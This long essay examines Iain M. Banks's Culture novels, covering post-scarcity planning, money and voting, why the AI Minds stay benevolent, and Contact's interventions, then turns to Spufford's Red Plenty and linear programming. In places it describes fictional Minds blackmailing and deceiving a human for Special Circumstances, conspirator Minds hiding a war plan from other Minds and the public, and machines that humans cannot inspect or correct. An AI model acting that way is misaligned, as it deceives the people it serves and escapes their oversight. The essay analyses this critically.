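The Culture's starships run on the Energy Grid, which lies between universes. Banks admits that he has no idea what it is. In the doctoral thesis *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Norman argues that the Grid also supplies the Culture's matter, so its habitats use up nothing finite. But Banks writes that even the Culture would rather collect matter than create it from nothing, and that its largest ships need raw material. The Culture therefore has limits, but they never prevent anyone from having a house or a boat.

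An intelligence, often a Mind, runs each Orbital from the Hub at its centre. The Hub manages or helps to manage manufacturing, transport and maintenance, and serves as a switchboard, library and traffic controller. The factories sit in hollows under the mountains, so the surface looks rural. According to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, everyone carries a terminal for asking questions and placing orders. Bellamy's and Bogdanov's planners had to forecast demand, but a Hub has so much spare capacity that it can presumably wait for orders.

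Banks leaves the Culture's dull work to machines, and says any job can be done by one well below the level at which it might become conscious. A computer that ran a Culture factory would astonish us, but to the Minds it is a glorified calculator, no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. Banks told Roberts (2014) in a 2010 email interview that such machines can't suffer or even feel bored. He doesn't explain how the Minds know where consciousness begins, and in Asimov's story nobody realised that Multivac wanted anything until Othman asked.

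People can still work if they like, and Banks thinks many would, because they hate feeling useless almost as much as they hate feeling exploited. The Culture therefore adjusts the amount of supervision in its factories to suit the number of people who want to supervise. Unlike Bogdanov's Mars, where people filled the jobs that needed doing, the Culture can find tasks for a thousand people who want to help at a shipyard that needs nobody.

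A volunteer who works out why the job exists may not feel very useful, a problem Banks seems to have seen. He told Roberts that people in the Culture make art for their own enjoyment, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better. He also said the wish not to feel useless is the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within, which is why it helps other civilisations.

### Why Banks preferred a plan

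In the essay, Banks says he believes that a planned economy can be more productive than a market, and morally better, a conviction he calls "profoundly unfashionable". He compares the market to evolution, because it tries everything and keeps what works. He might accept this if it never treated a conscious being purely as a resource. But he argues that the market can't distinguish between matter that nobody happens to be using and people in prolonged misery. Unsold bricks and unemployed bricklayers look much alike in the accounts, since each is a supply that nobody is buying at the going price, but only the bricklayers suffer.

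Banks argues that intelligence can look further ahead than the market and choose an aim. "The market merely shines", he writes, while "the planned lases", directing effort towards that aim as a laser sends all its light in one direction. He would leave some room for chance, and thinks that deciding how much would be among the most important choices in the plan. He also says the mass of citizens must take part, continually and decisively, in choosing the goals, designing the plans and carrying them out, a condition he believes every real planned economy has failed to meet. Lange had left open who should choose the objective function, a choice Banks gives to the citizens.

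He adds that the Culture has "gone beyond even that", to an economy so much a part of society that it hardly needs its own name and is limited only by imagination, philosophy, manners and a dislike of waste. The critic Farah Mendlesohn, whom Norman quotes, also denies that the Culture is a planned society and calls it a "neo-anarchist collection of individuals". Some critics have read the Culture as an American libertarian ideal. When Roberts told Banks this, he replied that the Culture has no money or private property.

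Banks's remark makes the novels weak evidence for his own argument. He recommends planning to societies that still have to choose whether scarce steel goes into trams or tractors, but the Culture seldom faces such choices, so the novels show little of how a democratic plan would make them. The Hub is still a machine planner in the sense that it runs the factories, but it rarely has to refuse anyone. Banks made a similar distinction to Roberts between a practical utopia, which any society can attempt by running itself for everyone's benefit, and an ideal one, which has post-scarcity and can do more or less as it pleases.

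The Culture has conventions instead of laws, and some of them save resources. Each part of an Orbital may have its own guidelines on how much air travel is appropriate, and most people consider a private starship wasteful. By custom each person gives birth to one child, so the population grows slowly. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties, or find sarcastic articles about themselves on the information network. Le Guin's Anarresti live under the same kind of informal power, but it does less damage in the Culture because disapproving neighbours can't deprive anyone of a home or food, and nobody has to be shamed into jobs like mercury mining.

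### Pylons in a wilderness

The Culture settles most political questions by referendum. Anyone can propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every human or machine with a reasonable claim to be affected can vote. A Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out the decision. People take turns helping, but Banks describes them as liaison officers with little power to make decisions. One of the few rules the Culture follows strictly is that the more a person wants power, the less of it they should get.

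A quarrel in *Look to Windward* (2000) gives an idea of how this works. A resident of the Orbital Masaq' wants to build a cable-car system across an area of wilderness. Norman recounts what happens:

1. The Hub refuses to build it, because it designed the place as a wilderness, and tells the man to do it himself.
2. It nevertheless gives him the manufacturing capacity and design time he needs, and he finds volunteers.
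3. Opponents, who call themselves the Preservationeers, start undoing his work.
4. A local vote fails to settle the matter. A long campaign follows, including votes on who may vote, until the ballot is open to the whole Orbital.
5. The man wins, on condition that he never does it again anywhere else.

The votes about voting are funny, but they can also largely decide the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people live near the wilderness and oppose the pylons by 700 to 300, while 9,000 people elsewhere would like to ride the cable cars and support the pylons by 6,000 to 3,000. The pylons lose if only the locals vote, but win by 6,300 to 3,700 if everyone does. Banks's rule gives a vote to anyone who is affected, but doesn't settle whether people who only want to ride the cable cars count as affected.

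The Hub disliked the project, yet it helped and then accepted the result. This is some evidence that a vote can bind a Mind, although the Hub had little to lose. Ships seem less obliging. Banks writes that even the most arrogant of them "at least pretend to listen" when their guests propose a detour to watch a supernova, or more parkland on board. If a ship pretends well enough, its guests can't tell whether it has considered their vote. Even if it visits the supernova, it may have been going there anyway. Elsewhere in the essay, Banks places humans on a starship somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites", so their votes are closer to requests.

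On an Orbital, custom gives the vote more weight, but much depends on what the Minds want. No law or police force could make a Hub obey, and the Hub runs the factories and transport that any rebels would need.

People's one real check is that they can leave. Banks argues that a ship or habitat that can feed and power itself is hard to hold by force, though a habitat can secede far more easily if its Hub agrees. The most important vote he describes was on whether to fight the Idirans, and the Culture's ships and habitats voted separately. The minority declared itself neutral and broke away. Long afterwards, millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals still belonged to this Peace faction.

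The Hub's calculations are harder to inspect than a firm's, because nobody on Masaq' could redo them. In the 1970s, Banks was a clerk on the building site of a Scottish power station, where he thought he had seen workers use pocket calculators to check whether the firm was cheating them. He agreed with Roberts, up to a point, that this had made him hopeful about technology.

### Tickets for Ziller's concert

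A saying in the Culture holds that "money is a sign of poverty". Banks explained in an interview quoted by Norman that a cheque book is a ration book, and people who have enough of everything don't need to ration it. In *Look to Windward*, he imagined a shortage on Masaq'. The famous composer Ziller, an exile from another civilisation, has written a symphony, and far more people want to hear it in person than the venue can seat.

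Masaq' has about 50 billion people, according to the Kirkus review of *Look to Windward*. If one in ten thousand wanted to attend a performance and the venue held 50,000, five million people would want seats and 99 in every 100 would miss out. The Energy Grid can't solve this, because a bigger venue would put more people further from the stage and a perfect recording isn't what they want. Norman finds a similar attachment in *The Player of Games* (1988), whose hero, Gurgeh, treasures a small cannon that a former lover forged for him. An exact copy made by a Mind wouldn't replace it, because she wouldn't have made it.

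People start to trade for tickets. They invite people they can't stand to dinner, and even agree to go camping with them. They offer sex, agree to pregnancies and alter their appearance. Their bargains eventually turn into something that "sounds remarkably like money".

Suppose Ana has a ticket and wants company on a cruise, while Ben wants the ticket but hates cruises. If they can only barter, they can't make a trade. But Ben is a good cook, so he can write Ana a promise of one dinner. She can accept it even if she isn't hungry, as long as she expects to find someone who will join her on the cruise in exchange for the dinner. Once people routinely accept promises they don't mean to use themselves, the promises are working as money.

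They have only half reinvented money, though, because they haven't agreed how many dinners a pregnancy is worth. The promises will buy very little after the concert, since the Hub gives away nearly everything else, and without courts to enforce them, they depend on Ben's reputation. *Dear Iain Banks 2* (2024), a blog post, cites the episode when asking whether anyone can banish money. It argues that money is useful for rationing scarce private goods and less useful for abundant public ones, such as the air and gravity on an Orbital, but can't draw a clear line between the two.

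The seats are scarce and private, so the episode fits Banks's saying fairly well: people on Masaq' are poor in concert tickets, and money appears. It fits less well with his claim that only imagination, philosophy and manners limit the Culture's economy. If the Hub held a lottery, many seats would go to people who barely cared. To choose the keenest listeners, it would have to judge how much millions of people love music. Trade gets the seats to those who will give up the most for them. Since the Hub provides everything else, they have to give up their time, their company (on camping trips, for example) and their bodies, whereas ordinary tickets would have required only money.

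### What market liberals say

Market liberals, who value markets for the freedom they allow as well as the wealth they produce, object to Banks's picture of a blind market and an intelligent plan. Every firm and household in a market plans, as Hayek had said. These plans run in parallel, and most of them can fail without taking the rest of the economy along. If five firms each try a different design of tram, and each design has a one in five chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

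1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

A planner who picks a single design has a 0.2 chance of success. The planner could pay for all five designs, but only once somebody had thought of them. Market liberals conclude that nobody can plan innovation collectively, because nobody knows in advance what form it will take. Citizens can't vote for an invention that no one has imagined. To the objection about treating people as resources, market liberals reply that centrally planned economies did that, and they point to the Soviet labour camps.

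Banks could answer the last charge by saying, correctly, that the Soviet Union never let its citizens set the goals. But if no planned economy ever has, he also has no example of one that did so and succeeded.

Banks has a better reply on innovation, though he doesn't make it in the essay. A plan can set aside resources for projects its planners haven't thought of, and the Hub does this when it lends factory capacity to a man whose cable cars it dislikes. In a market, the man would first have had to persuade someone with money. On Masaq', all five tram designers and a thousand others with worse ideas could build their prototypes. This reply works because the Culture has capacity to spare. If planners had only 1,000 tonnes of steel to share out, each prototype would use steel that could have made a tractor, and someone would have to refuse most of the inventors. Investors have a reason to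 choose carefully because they lose their own money if they choose badly, but Banks doesn't say what would make voters in a planned economy equally careful.

His moral objection is stronger. A thousand firms that plan separately may all ignore the unemployed bricklayers, because none of them has a reason to hire one. A market liberal can answer that the state should tax the firms and support the bricklayers. Banks thinks that changes drastic enough to correct this neglect would probably greatly reduce the market's efficiency, but he gives no evidence, and rich countries with large welfare states count against his view.

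Banks also never shows how the Culture weighs one want against another. A vote doesn't measure how much people care, so the 3,700 who lose the vote on the pylons may care ten times as much as the 6,300 who win. Prices do reflect how much people care, but they also reflect how much money people have, and socialists have long objected that the rich can therefore outbid the poor. That objection would have little force in the Culture, where everyone could start with the same amount of money.

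Voting on the goal also leaves most of the plan undecided. If the passengers on a ship vote for more parkland, something else has to shrink, perhaps the workshops, the concert halls or some people's homes. To choose, the Mind needs to know how many homes a hectare of park is worth, and Banks doesn't say where it gets that number.

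## Why the Culture's Minds are benevolent, and whether the explanation holds

A Mind that weighs homes against parkland could easily favour itself, so Banks's utopia depends on the Minds meaning well. He never explained in one place why they do, but he gave partial answers in his 1994 essay, in the novels and in interviews. Some are about how machines design other machines, and the rest are about what happens when a design goes wrong.

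### Four desires, none of them kindness

Banks writes in the essay that for nearly all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed other AIs within very broad limits. A new AI must want to live, experience things and understand them, and it must find its own existence and thinking rewarding.

None of these is a desire for anyone else's welfare. Suppose a Mind with all four is studying a planet where a civil war is about to break out. It could stop the war and save many lives, but it has never seen this species fight, so it would learn more by watching. To choose to stop the war, it would also need some concern for the people. Banks accepts that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers. If they didn't refuse, he thinks they might well agree to help, and he suggests in passing that the design of their software could make this more likely.

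Banks gives a fuller answer in *Look to Windward*. According to Nussbaum's (2013) review, *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks*, a long passage in the novel explains that AIs always reflect the core traits and assumptions of the society that built them, however far they surpass it. A Mind with no cultural baggage, known as a "Perfect AI", always *Sublimes* immediately, leaving the physical universe for another kind of existence. The Culture takes this almost as a personal insult.

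In Banks's universe, intelligence alone doesn't produce good will. A Perfect AI, a brilliant machine with no inherited values, does people no harm but doesn't stay to help them. Banks told Roberts that Subliming is ultimately selfish, and that the Culture has put it off to make the physical universe a better place. In the same interview he argued that empathy and altruism belong to sentient beings in general more than to humans in particular. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if any sentient being tended towards altruism, a Perfect AI should sometimes stay.

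*the culture novels as a dystopia*, which was on the discussion forum LessWrong by September 2025, reaches the same conclusion another way. The novels contain plenty of superintelligences outside the Culture that don't share its values, so intelligence alone can't explain why the Minds are good. They are good because a fairly kind society built the first ones, which passed on its values. Subliming may help, since a Mind that doesn't care about people is free to leave, but it wouldn't remove a Mind that stays because it enjoys running things.

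A Mind can lose a desire it was designed to have. The Hub of Masaq', which helped with the cable cars, fought in the war against the Idirans some eight hundred years earlier and lost its twin there. Nussbaum describes it as an old soldier, haunted by what it did, that has decided to die when the light of an exploding star from that war reaches the Orbital. Its designers presumably made it want to live, as Banks's essay requires, but it now wants to die, as Asimov's Multivac did. Unlike Multivac, it first makes sure that its death won't hurt anyone. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, lists highly developed emotions among the traits Minds share with humans, which makes the change easier to believe. The Hub still cared about others after it stopped wanting to live, but another Mind could lose its concern for others instead.

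### Why not fill the universe with copies?

Banks also considers a machine that would copy itself until the universe contained nothing else, unless somebody stopped it. He asks, "where is the fun in that?" He argues that interest comes from getting to know the unknown, so any self-respecting AI would find the project mad and, worse, boring, and would hate a uniform universe that held no surprises.

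This explains well why a curious machine wouldn't copy itself endlessly, but it doesn't show that an intelligent machine has to be curious. The Culture's AIs want new experiences because their designers made them that way. A machine that wanted only more copies of itself wouldn't tire of copying, just as Williamson's humanoids didn't tire of preventing accidents, and greater intelligence would only help it copy faster.

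Banks partly concedes the point, writing that such machines do appear now and then, probably by accident, but seldom last long against beings with "a more rounded wit", who alter their software a little and make friends. That is possible only if somebody finds the machine early or is much stronger than it. If the number of copies doubled every month, one machine would become 4,096 in a year and nearly 17 million in two. The Culture can deal with this because it already has many well-meaning Minds, so the argument can't explain how it came to have them.

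### The drone that turned out badly

Banks admits that a small number of the Culture's AIs have personality problems. These AIs may choose cooperative redesign, a more limited role or supervised exile. The options are humane, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and cooperative redesign needs the AI's agreement.

In *The Player of Games*, Mawhrin-Skel is a drone, a small intelligent robot, built for Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service. Its personality proved unsuitable and it refused to change, so it lost its weapons and its job, and it now lives resentfully among civilians. It tempts Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, into cheating in a match, then threatens to expose him unless he helps it get its job back. Under this pressure, Gurgeh accepts a mission he had been reluctant to take. He travels to the Empire of Azad, where a tournament of a hugely complicated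 game decides who will be emperor.

At the end, the narrator reveals that it is both Mawhrin-Skel and Flere-Imsaho, the fussy drone that accompanied Gurgeh throughout the journey. The misfit was a secret agent all along, and Special Circumstances had blackmailed Gurgeh, a Culture citizen, into going. Gurgeh never finds out. Alan Jacobs writes in The New Atlantis that no Mind in Banks's fiction ever harms a person. That is true of Gurgeh only if blackmail on the Minds' behalf doesn't count as harm.

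The Minds wanted to bring down Azad, a cruel empire. Heath points out in *Why the Culture Wins* that the game holds Azad together, and that the social structure collapses when the emperor loses. A reader commenting on *the culture novels as a dystopia* suggests that the Minds could have crushed Azad by force, but that using Gurgeh as a human front probably led to fewer deaths.

The same reader notices that the drone Flere-Imsaho also watches over Gurgeh's values. In Azad, Gurgeh stops speaking Marain, the Culture's language, which Minds designed, and the drone sees his personality change. Banks told Roberts that Marain was an attempt to create a language that was free from cultural bias and also encouraged people to think clearly and even humanely, "so not really culturally neutral at all, then". The Minds, like the Strugatskys' Teachers, therefore help form the wants they later satisfy.

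### Who checks the Minds?

Banks's essay doesn't discuss whether the snubs that keep people in line also work on Minds, but in his novel *Excession* (1996) they fail to stop one. A ship called the Grey Area reads people's thoughts without permission, to find those who have taken part in genocide and make them suffer for it. The Culture has no law against this, but other Minds find it disgusting, so they avoid the ship and call it by an obscene nickname. The ship keeps its engines and powers, and carries on. Shunning can only punish acts that other Minds know about, and it only restrains a Mind that cares what they think.

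The conspirators in the same novel, a group of respected Minds, hide their plan from the others. They want to deal with the Affront, a species that delights in cruelty. When a mysterious object older than the universe appears, they use it as bait. They help the Affront to seize a store of the Culture's old warships, expecting it to start a war, lose, and give the Culture an excuse to reform it. The Culture does not vote on the plan. Damnjanović (2023) remarks in a footnote to *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism* that *Excession* somewhat undermines the idea that the Culture decides everything democratically.

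The conspirators have good will, at least towards the Affront's victims, but no respect for the people who would have to fight. Other Minds uncover the plot and the war is soon over. This one check works because Minds disagree with one another and some of them are suspicious.

How much safety this provides depends on how different they are. Say that each Mind would miss a dangerous flaw in another Mind one time in ten. If three of them look independently, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 times:

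0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

But if three inspectors share a blind spot, they are no better than one, and the flaw gets through one time in ten. Minds that come from the same line of designers and learn the same values are quite likely to share blind spots. A belief that it is all right to deceive humans for a good cause, for instance, might not strike any of them as a flaw.

In *Excession*, Minds occasionally drift so far that they go rogue and the others destroy them. *the culture novels as a dystopia* takes this to suggest that Minds can't reliably make good Minds, and can't or won't inspect one another before the damage begins. On this reading, the established Minds stay in charge through strength and surveillance. A commenter replies that the Minds may well have solved the problem for machines less intelligent than themselves. That would cover the factory computers and perhaps the drones,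 but not the Minds, which have most of the power.

People play little part in keeping the Minds benevolent, since they can't inspect or repair one. A commentator quoted in *The Culture*, an archived Wikipedia article, thinks Banks deliberately took what is best in humans and placed it "beyond corruption, which means out of human control".

### The founding that Banks left out

If good Minds come from good Minds, their benevolence depends heavily on the first ones. In his essay, Banks dates the Culture's beginnings to about nine thousand years before the stories, when ships and space habitats formed an alliance against the states and companies they came from. He assumes that earlier revolts had failed, but argues that the rebels needed to succeed only once because the rulers had to defeat every revolt. AI arrived at about the same time, and people and machines at first struggled together to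 survive.

Banks writes that the Culture's founding was "a lot less easy and more troubled" than its later manner suggests, and too complicated to relate. When Roberts asked how much conflict there had been, he replied, "A lot, probably", but said he had never worked it out. He was leaving it open in case he wanted to set a story in that period, though he suspected that only the mature Culture really interested him.

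Somebody other than a Mind had to design the first AIs, decide they were trustworthy, and let them run the air supply, the factories and the weapons. Banks leaves out this period, when people could still have corrected a mistake. He doesn't explain how anyone tested the AIs or whether people could take back control.

His essay offers a partial explanation. He argues that everyone aboard a ship in space depends on everyone else, so its society has to be cooperative. An early AI that needed human engineers had a reason to treat them well. But the Minds stopped needing engineers thousands of years ago. If they are still kind, it is presumably because each generation of Minds has built kindness into the next.

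*the culture novels as a dystopia* calls this value lock-in, and attributes some of the Culture's odder behavior to it, including its refusal to Sublime. Lock-in keeps the Minds' values from drifting, but it also preserves any mistakes in the founders' values. If the founders cared more about comfort than independence, so would every later Mind. One commenter answers that some lock-in is unavoidable, because even "live and let live" is a value, and many people reject it.

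Banks didn't claim to have solved this. He told Roberts that debates about what AIs would be like were probably worth having but premature. He hoped that people might one day invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are". In an interview quoted in The New Atlantis, Science Fiction Weekly asked him whether gods would really be like his Minds, and he answered, "If we're lucky."

### Contact and its statistics

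Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, extends the Minds' planning to people who never asked for it. Its secret service, Special Circumstances, does the same kind of work as the Strugatskys' Progressors. Banks told Roberts that he invented the Culture to provide decent employers for Zakalwe, the mercenary in *Use of Weapons* (1990). The Culture therefore had to be able to prove that its interference generally did good. He said the proof always had "something to do with statistics".

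*Look to Windward* is about a failed intervention. As Nussbaum recounts, the Chelgrians had lived under a rigid caste system for thousands of years. The Culture secretly arranged for a low-caste politician to win high office and start reforms. The lower castes gained control of the army and took revenge in a short war that killed five billion people. The war ended only after the Culture admitted what it had done.

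To see how statistics could justify such a policy, imagine that a successful intervention saves 10 million lives and a failure costs 5 billion. With one failure in 1,000 attempts, the total is

999 × 10 million − 5 billion = 4.99 billion lives saved.

With two failures it is

998 × 10 million − 10 billion = −20 million.

The policy does enormous good at one failure rate and slight harm at another that looks much the same, and the Culture would find it hard to tell which rate was the true one. If the true rate were two in 1,000, the Culture would have about a 41 percent chance of seeing no more than one failure in the first 1,000 attempts.

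Roberts asked Banks whether the Chelgrian war showed that the statistical approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks said it only proved that "you'll never get it right every time". The Culture admits its mistake, adds the lesson to its statistics, and takes fewer risks in later interventions. This is a reasonable way to learn from small, frequent errors but a terrible way to learn about rare disasters, since billions of people may die for each new piece of data.

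Calculating how many lives the Culture saves also requires knowing what would have happened without its intervention. In "The State of the Art", a novella in which Contact visits Earth in 1977, an agent named Sma urges the Culture to step in. The Culture decides to leave Earth alone as a control, to compare with the worlds it does help. This is scientifically sensible, but if the statistics are right and intervention usually saves lives, people on Earth are dying for the sake of the comparison without having agreed to it.

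The next difficulty is defining the objective function. Deaths are fairly easy to count, but Contact also wants societies to become better, and it has to decide what that means. Heath argues that it helps the side that shares the Culture's values. This looks like justice to people in the Culture, but outsiders see it making copies of itself, much like the Borg, the villains in *Star Trek* who absorb every society they meet. He quotes Beychae, a politician in *Use of Weapons*, who suspects the Culture of believing that machines should run every civilisation, and adds, "Fewer people want that." If resemblance to the Culture counts as improvement, Contact will appear successful even where people would have preferred something else.

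Heath goes too far when he concludes that the Culture's only purpose is to reproduce itself. In Banks's essay, Contact prefers to help others develop their own potential without turning them into miniature Cultures, and the Culture generally discourages immigration because it looks too much like colonialism. But this is how the policy's supporters would describe it. Sma is more candid when Zakalwe asks her whether Special Circumstances is really on the right side. She answers that "we think we're right" but "we can never be sure".

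Jacobs compares Special Circumstances to the locked closet in Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. He also wonders why such intelligent Minds failed to foresee the Chelgrian war. He answers that their power is largely the power to control. They can manage people who speak their language and use their drugs, but they are much worse at predicting anyone else. If he is right, thousands of peaceful years on the Orbitals are weak evidence that the Minds can plan well for Chel.

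Jacobs finds a killing at the end of the novel more disturbing. The Culture sends an artificial assassin after one of the Chelgrians who plotted against it, and the assassin tortures him to death, although there are no witnesses to frighten. Jacobs allows that Banks may just have been careless, but asks whether something in the Culture's benevolence has gone wrong.

Nussbaum, by contrast, thinks the Chelgrian war is too easy a case for the Culture's critics, because anyone can condemn an intervention that kills five billion people. She asks instead whether the Culture may interfere even when everything goes to plan, since the people it helps might have reached a free society on their own. Banks answered this kind of objection modestly. He told Roberts that the Culture at its worst is like a lady of the manor taking a basket of bread to the villagers, which is "still better than nothing",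 though he added that the Culture, unlike the lady, didn't help to make them poor.

### Passengers in their own story

Horza, the hero of Banks's first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas*, makes the case against the Minds. He fights for the Idirans, religious conquerors of another species, because he thinks the Culture's people have surrendered their humanity to machines. A LessWrong reader, conscious bob, quotes a prediction from the book that one day the Minds would start thinking "how wasteful and inefficient" the humans were. It is sensible to fear that the Minds' attitude could drift in this way, since the humans couldn't do much about it. The Minds never turn on them in the later novels, but that was Banks's choice, and he admitted to Roberts that he probably endorsed the Culture's point of view too much.

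Heath thinks that Horza's deeper objection is to a life without meaning. The Idirans are fanatics, but what they do matters to them. In the Culture everything has become an optional hobby, so little changes if a person gives it up. Contact fills the gap by giving people a mission. The Culture therefore has a strong reason to keep interfering, whatever the statistics show. Nussbaum quotes a Chelgrian in *Look to Windward* who makes a similar accusation, asking whether anyone has heard a single Culture citizen suggest disbanding Contact after the war.

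Banks had little patience with the idea that people need hardship. He told CNN, in an interview quoted by The New Atlantis, that the struggle for existence is mostly a boring grind, and that he would happily trade it in. This answers people who want hardship back, but it doesn't address the objection that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raises in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). Yudkowsky wants people to keep the Culture's health and wealth, and to live longer than its citizens do, but he objects that the Minds have taken over as the main characters.

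He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. He tests whether the Minds are part of what makes the Culture good by imagining the same quality of life without them. If you would prefer that, he argues, you only accept the Minds for the sake of the wealth, and they are not part of what makes the Culture good. He answers the objection that nobody could have the wealth without the Minds by saying that this only makes them a necessary evil.

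Yudkowsky argues that Contact's good works can't justify life in the Culture. A good life there would need no justification, and Contact couldn't justify a bad one, because the victims may eventually run out and the Minds could rescue them faster without human help. He would either keep superintelligences out of the places where people live and compete, or change people's emotions so that they don't mind the superintelligences' presence. He would also let people grow gradually into Minds, which hardly anyone in the Culture seems to want.

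His argument is hard to answer because it grants the Minds perfect good will. The Minds may give people everything they want except the chance to matter, which they can't give without stepping back. Some readers think stepping back would be worse. One commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* argues that humans need something like the Minds to protect them from humans who want power. Another, writing under *the culture novels as a dystopia*, doubts that the Culture could have won the Idiran War if humans had made the final decisions. He says he would let the program Stockfish choose his moves if his life depended on a chess game against Garry Kasparov.

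If the only aim were to survive, most people would let Stockfish play for them. But a person who wants to play chess gains nothing by doing that. Gurgeh is somewhere in between. He outplays the emperor of Azad by his own skill, and it matters to millions of people, but the Minds chose the game, the opponent and the moment, and they never told him how they had got him to play.

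## Red Plenty and the Soviet dream of the optimal plan (2010)

*Red Plenty* (2010), by the English writer Francis Spufford, is about Soviet mathematicians who believed around 1960 that they could plan their country's economy well enough to overtake America. Its linked chapters are set between 1938 and 1970. The Soviet Union had very few computers and, unlike the Culture, whose machines can build almost anything, it constantly had to choose what to produce.

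Spufford's first sentence is "This is not a novel." He calls the book a fairytale whose hero is the idea that planning would make Soviet citizens the richest people in the world. According to Danny Reviews, it has eighteen chapters and thirteen viewpoint characters. Short historical essays come between the chapters, and notes at the back explain what is documented and what Spufford made up. A cast list marks the real people with a star. Among the invented characters, the ambitious young economist Emil Shaidullin roughly stands in for Abel Aganbegyan, and the biologist Zoya Vaynshteyn for Raissa Berg.

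Spufford doesn't read Russian. In *Response Part 2*, part of an online seminar about the book, Spufford (2012) admits that all his material was second-hand and that he often looked for facts to support a piece of story he already knew he needed. The book is therefore better evidence of the planners' arguments than of any particular event, and it needs checking against historians' accounts.

### The Plywood Trust's problem

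Leonid Kantorovich (1912–86) was a professor of mathematics in Leningrad when the Plywood Trust asked him for help. The trust made many kinds of plywood on many different machines and wanted to know how to divide its wood among the machines. Ordinary algebra couldn't give a single answer because the problem had far fewer equations than unknowns, so an infinite number of plans would satisfy them. According to NeMoskva (2026), a brute-force search would have meant solving five billion systems of equations with twelve unknowns each.

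Kantorovich realised that he could rank the possible plans by how much they produced and look only for the best one. In *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, his autobiography for the Nobel committee, he dates the request to 1938, as Spufford does, but Gardner (1990) dates it to 1937. Kantorovich published the method in a booklet in 1939. NeMoskva reports that it raised productivity by 5 percent, but Spufford writes in his notes that nobody is sure the trust ever used it, and that quite possibly it didn't.

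In the book, Kantorovich thinks the idea through on a crowded tram and guesses that the method could get 3 percent more out of any factory. Then he wonders why he shouldn't treat each factory as one machine and optimise the whole country. He reckons that an extra 3 percent a year would make the country half as rich again after a decade. This is too high, since 3 percent compounded over ten years comes to about 34 percent, and reaching 50 percent would take nearly fourteen years. Spufford adds in his notes that the gains would compound only because the Soviet economy put so much of its output into building more factories.

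### How linear programming finds a plan

*Linear programming*, as Kantorovich's method came to be called, finds the best plan when the score and all the limits are weighted sums. Imagine a works that makes x crates of aircraft plywood and y crates of furniture plywood. Every crate takes one machine hour. An aircraft crate takes two units of timber and a furniture crate takes one. The works has 100 machine hours and 150 units of timber, and the planners score an aircraft crate at 3 and a furniture crate at 2. The problem is to

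maximise 3x + 2y

subject to x + y ≤ 100 and 2x + y ≤ 150, with neither x nor y below zero.

On a graph, the limits are straight lines that enclose a four-sided area of possible plans. Because the score also rises in a straight line, no plan scores higher than the best corner, so a planner only has to check the corners.

| Aircraft crates (x) | Furniture crates (y) | Hours used | Timber used | Score, 3x + 2y | Score, 3x + 4y |
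|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 75 | 150 | 225 | 225 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 350 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 |

The best plan is 50 crates of each type, with a score of 250. With one more unit of timber, the works could make 51 aircraft crates and 49 furniture crates, which score 251. The *shadow price* of a scarce input is how much the plan's score would rise with one more unit of it, so timber's shadow price is 1. The shadow price of a machine hour is also 1, since 101 hours would allow 49 aircraft crates and 52 furniture crates, which also score 251.

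Kantorovich's prices provided the common unit that Mises thought only a market could supply. They let a manager judge a new idea without seeing the rest of the plan. Suppose an engineer designs a plywood for boats that takes one hour and three units of timber per crate. Its inputs are worth 1 + 3 = 4, so the factory should make it only if the planners score a crate above 4.

The unit depends on the goal, however. If the planners raise the score of a furniture crate from 2 to 4, the best plan becomes no aircraft plywood and 100 crates of furniture plywood, as the last column shows. Fifty units of timber are left over, so an extra unit is worth nothing, while an extra machine hour is now worth 4. Timber has lost its value because the planners changed a score, even though the supplies of timber and machine time are the same.

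Kantorovich let the planners choose the mix of goods, then maximised the output of that mix. Spufford's notes contrast him with the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who independently developed similar methods in the United States and later shared the Nobel Prize with him. Koopmans counted any mix of goods as efficient if the same resources could not produce more.

### Optimal prices or a computer without money

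By the 1960s Kantorovich has followers, and Emil is the one who knows how to talk to politicians. The group wants planners to set the goal, computers to calculate the shadow prices, and managers to seek the highest profit at those prices. In *Response*, Spufford (2012) explains why he found this attractive. As he understands it, Kantorovich proved that such prices exist for any plan, so a country could steer towards an agreed goal while leaving the details to people on the spot.

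Their rival is Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kiev. The novel describes his scheme as an "all-seeing, all-knowing computer" that would run the physical economy directly, "with no need for money" (quoted in a reader's comment under Scialabba, 2012, *To market, to market … or not?*). In the plywood example, Glushkov's computer would send the manager an order for 50 crates of each kind, while Emil's would send him the prices of timber and machine time. Both products exactly break even at those prices, so the manager would also have to look at his stock, and would arrive at 50 of each by using it all up.

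The economists in the novel enjoy a paper showing that Glushkov's program would take about a hundred million years to run. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi 2012) applies the same objection to optimal planning in general. But the economists mocking Glushkov are his competitors, and New East Digital Archive describes a less extreme design, with some 20,000 computers at the main places of production, hundreds of regional centres and a hub in Moscow. Workers and managers with permission could enter data themselves, and electronic receipts would replace cash. Glushkov's camp and the economists were also less separate than they are in the novel. *Programming the USSR*, a historical article on Kantorovich, cites the historian Benjamin Peters for the view that Glushkov's efforts to reshape planning overlapped with those of Kantorovich's group in the Academy of Sciences.

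Emil's scheme had a political weakness that Glushkov's didn't, because its profits and prices sounded like capitalism. Kantorovich always denied that his own system resembled a market. Spufford portrays him as a true believer, but became less sure after reading Shalizi's essay. Spufford thought the denial rested on reasoning too crude for so good a mathematician, and that Kantorovich must have known what he was doing.

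### Potatoes from the photograph

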